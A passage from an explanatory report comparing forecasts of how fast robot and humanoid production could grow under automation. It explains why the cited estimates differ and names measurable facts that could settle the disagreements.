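| Forethought | Robot stock | Robots | Full automation of physical work | Factories and other capital | Doubles in about a year, then faster |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, steady growth | Physical output | Robots and AI | Economy already organised for growth | Machines, buildings, energy | Doubles in 9 to 14 months if almost everything is reinvested |
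| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, transition | Energy output | Robots and AI | Present US economy, fully automated | Industries that make capital goods | Doubles in 4 to 5 years |
| Lee | Working robots | People, with some automation | Prototype with human abilities | Reliability, repair, approvals | 100 million to 1 billion in 10 to 20 years |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these assumptions. For example, Denain and Rivière forecast that humanoid output will double every seven months with human labour, while Forethought estimates that the robot stock would double about once a year with robot labour. Forethought's rate is slower because of the industry's size, not because robots would slow it down. A small industry can grow faster than the economy around it by buying steel, hiring workers and taking over machine shops, but Forethought describes an industry so large that it has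 to reproduce nearly everything it uses. Using robots to build robots would make the greatest difference when robot makers could no longer expand by drawing on the rest of the economy.

The starting dates also mean different things. Lee could accept Binder's doubling time for a fully automated economy and still expect few robots by 2040, because Lee thinks full automation is probably decades away. Binder takes no position on the date and treats even 2050 as possible for AGI. Owners and governments would choose how much of an automated economy's output to reinvest, so researchers cannot determine that share in advance by studying factories.

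Other differences concern facts that people could measure within a few years. One is how quickly reducer makers can expand once they have firm orders. Another is how long humanoids last in daily use, which would show whether repairs hold them back, as Lee expects. A third is the learning rate. Two more years of prices for comparable models would show whether costs fall by 8 or 20 percent per doubling.

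The tenfold gap between the estimates based on weight and on floor space should also become easier to judge. Tesla is trying to make a million robots a year in a space that used to produce far fewer cars. If it succeeds, car plants could make many more robots than the floor-space estimate implies, and Todd's figure of a billion would look more plausible, provided that suppliers could make enough gears.
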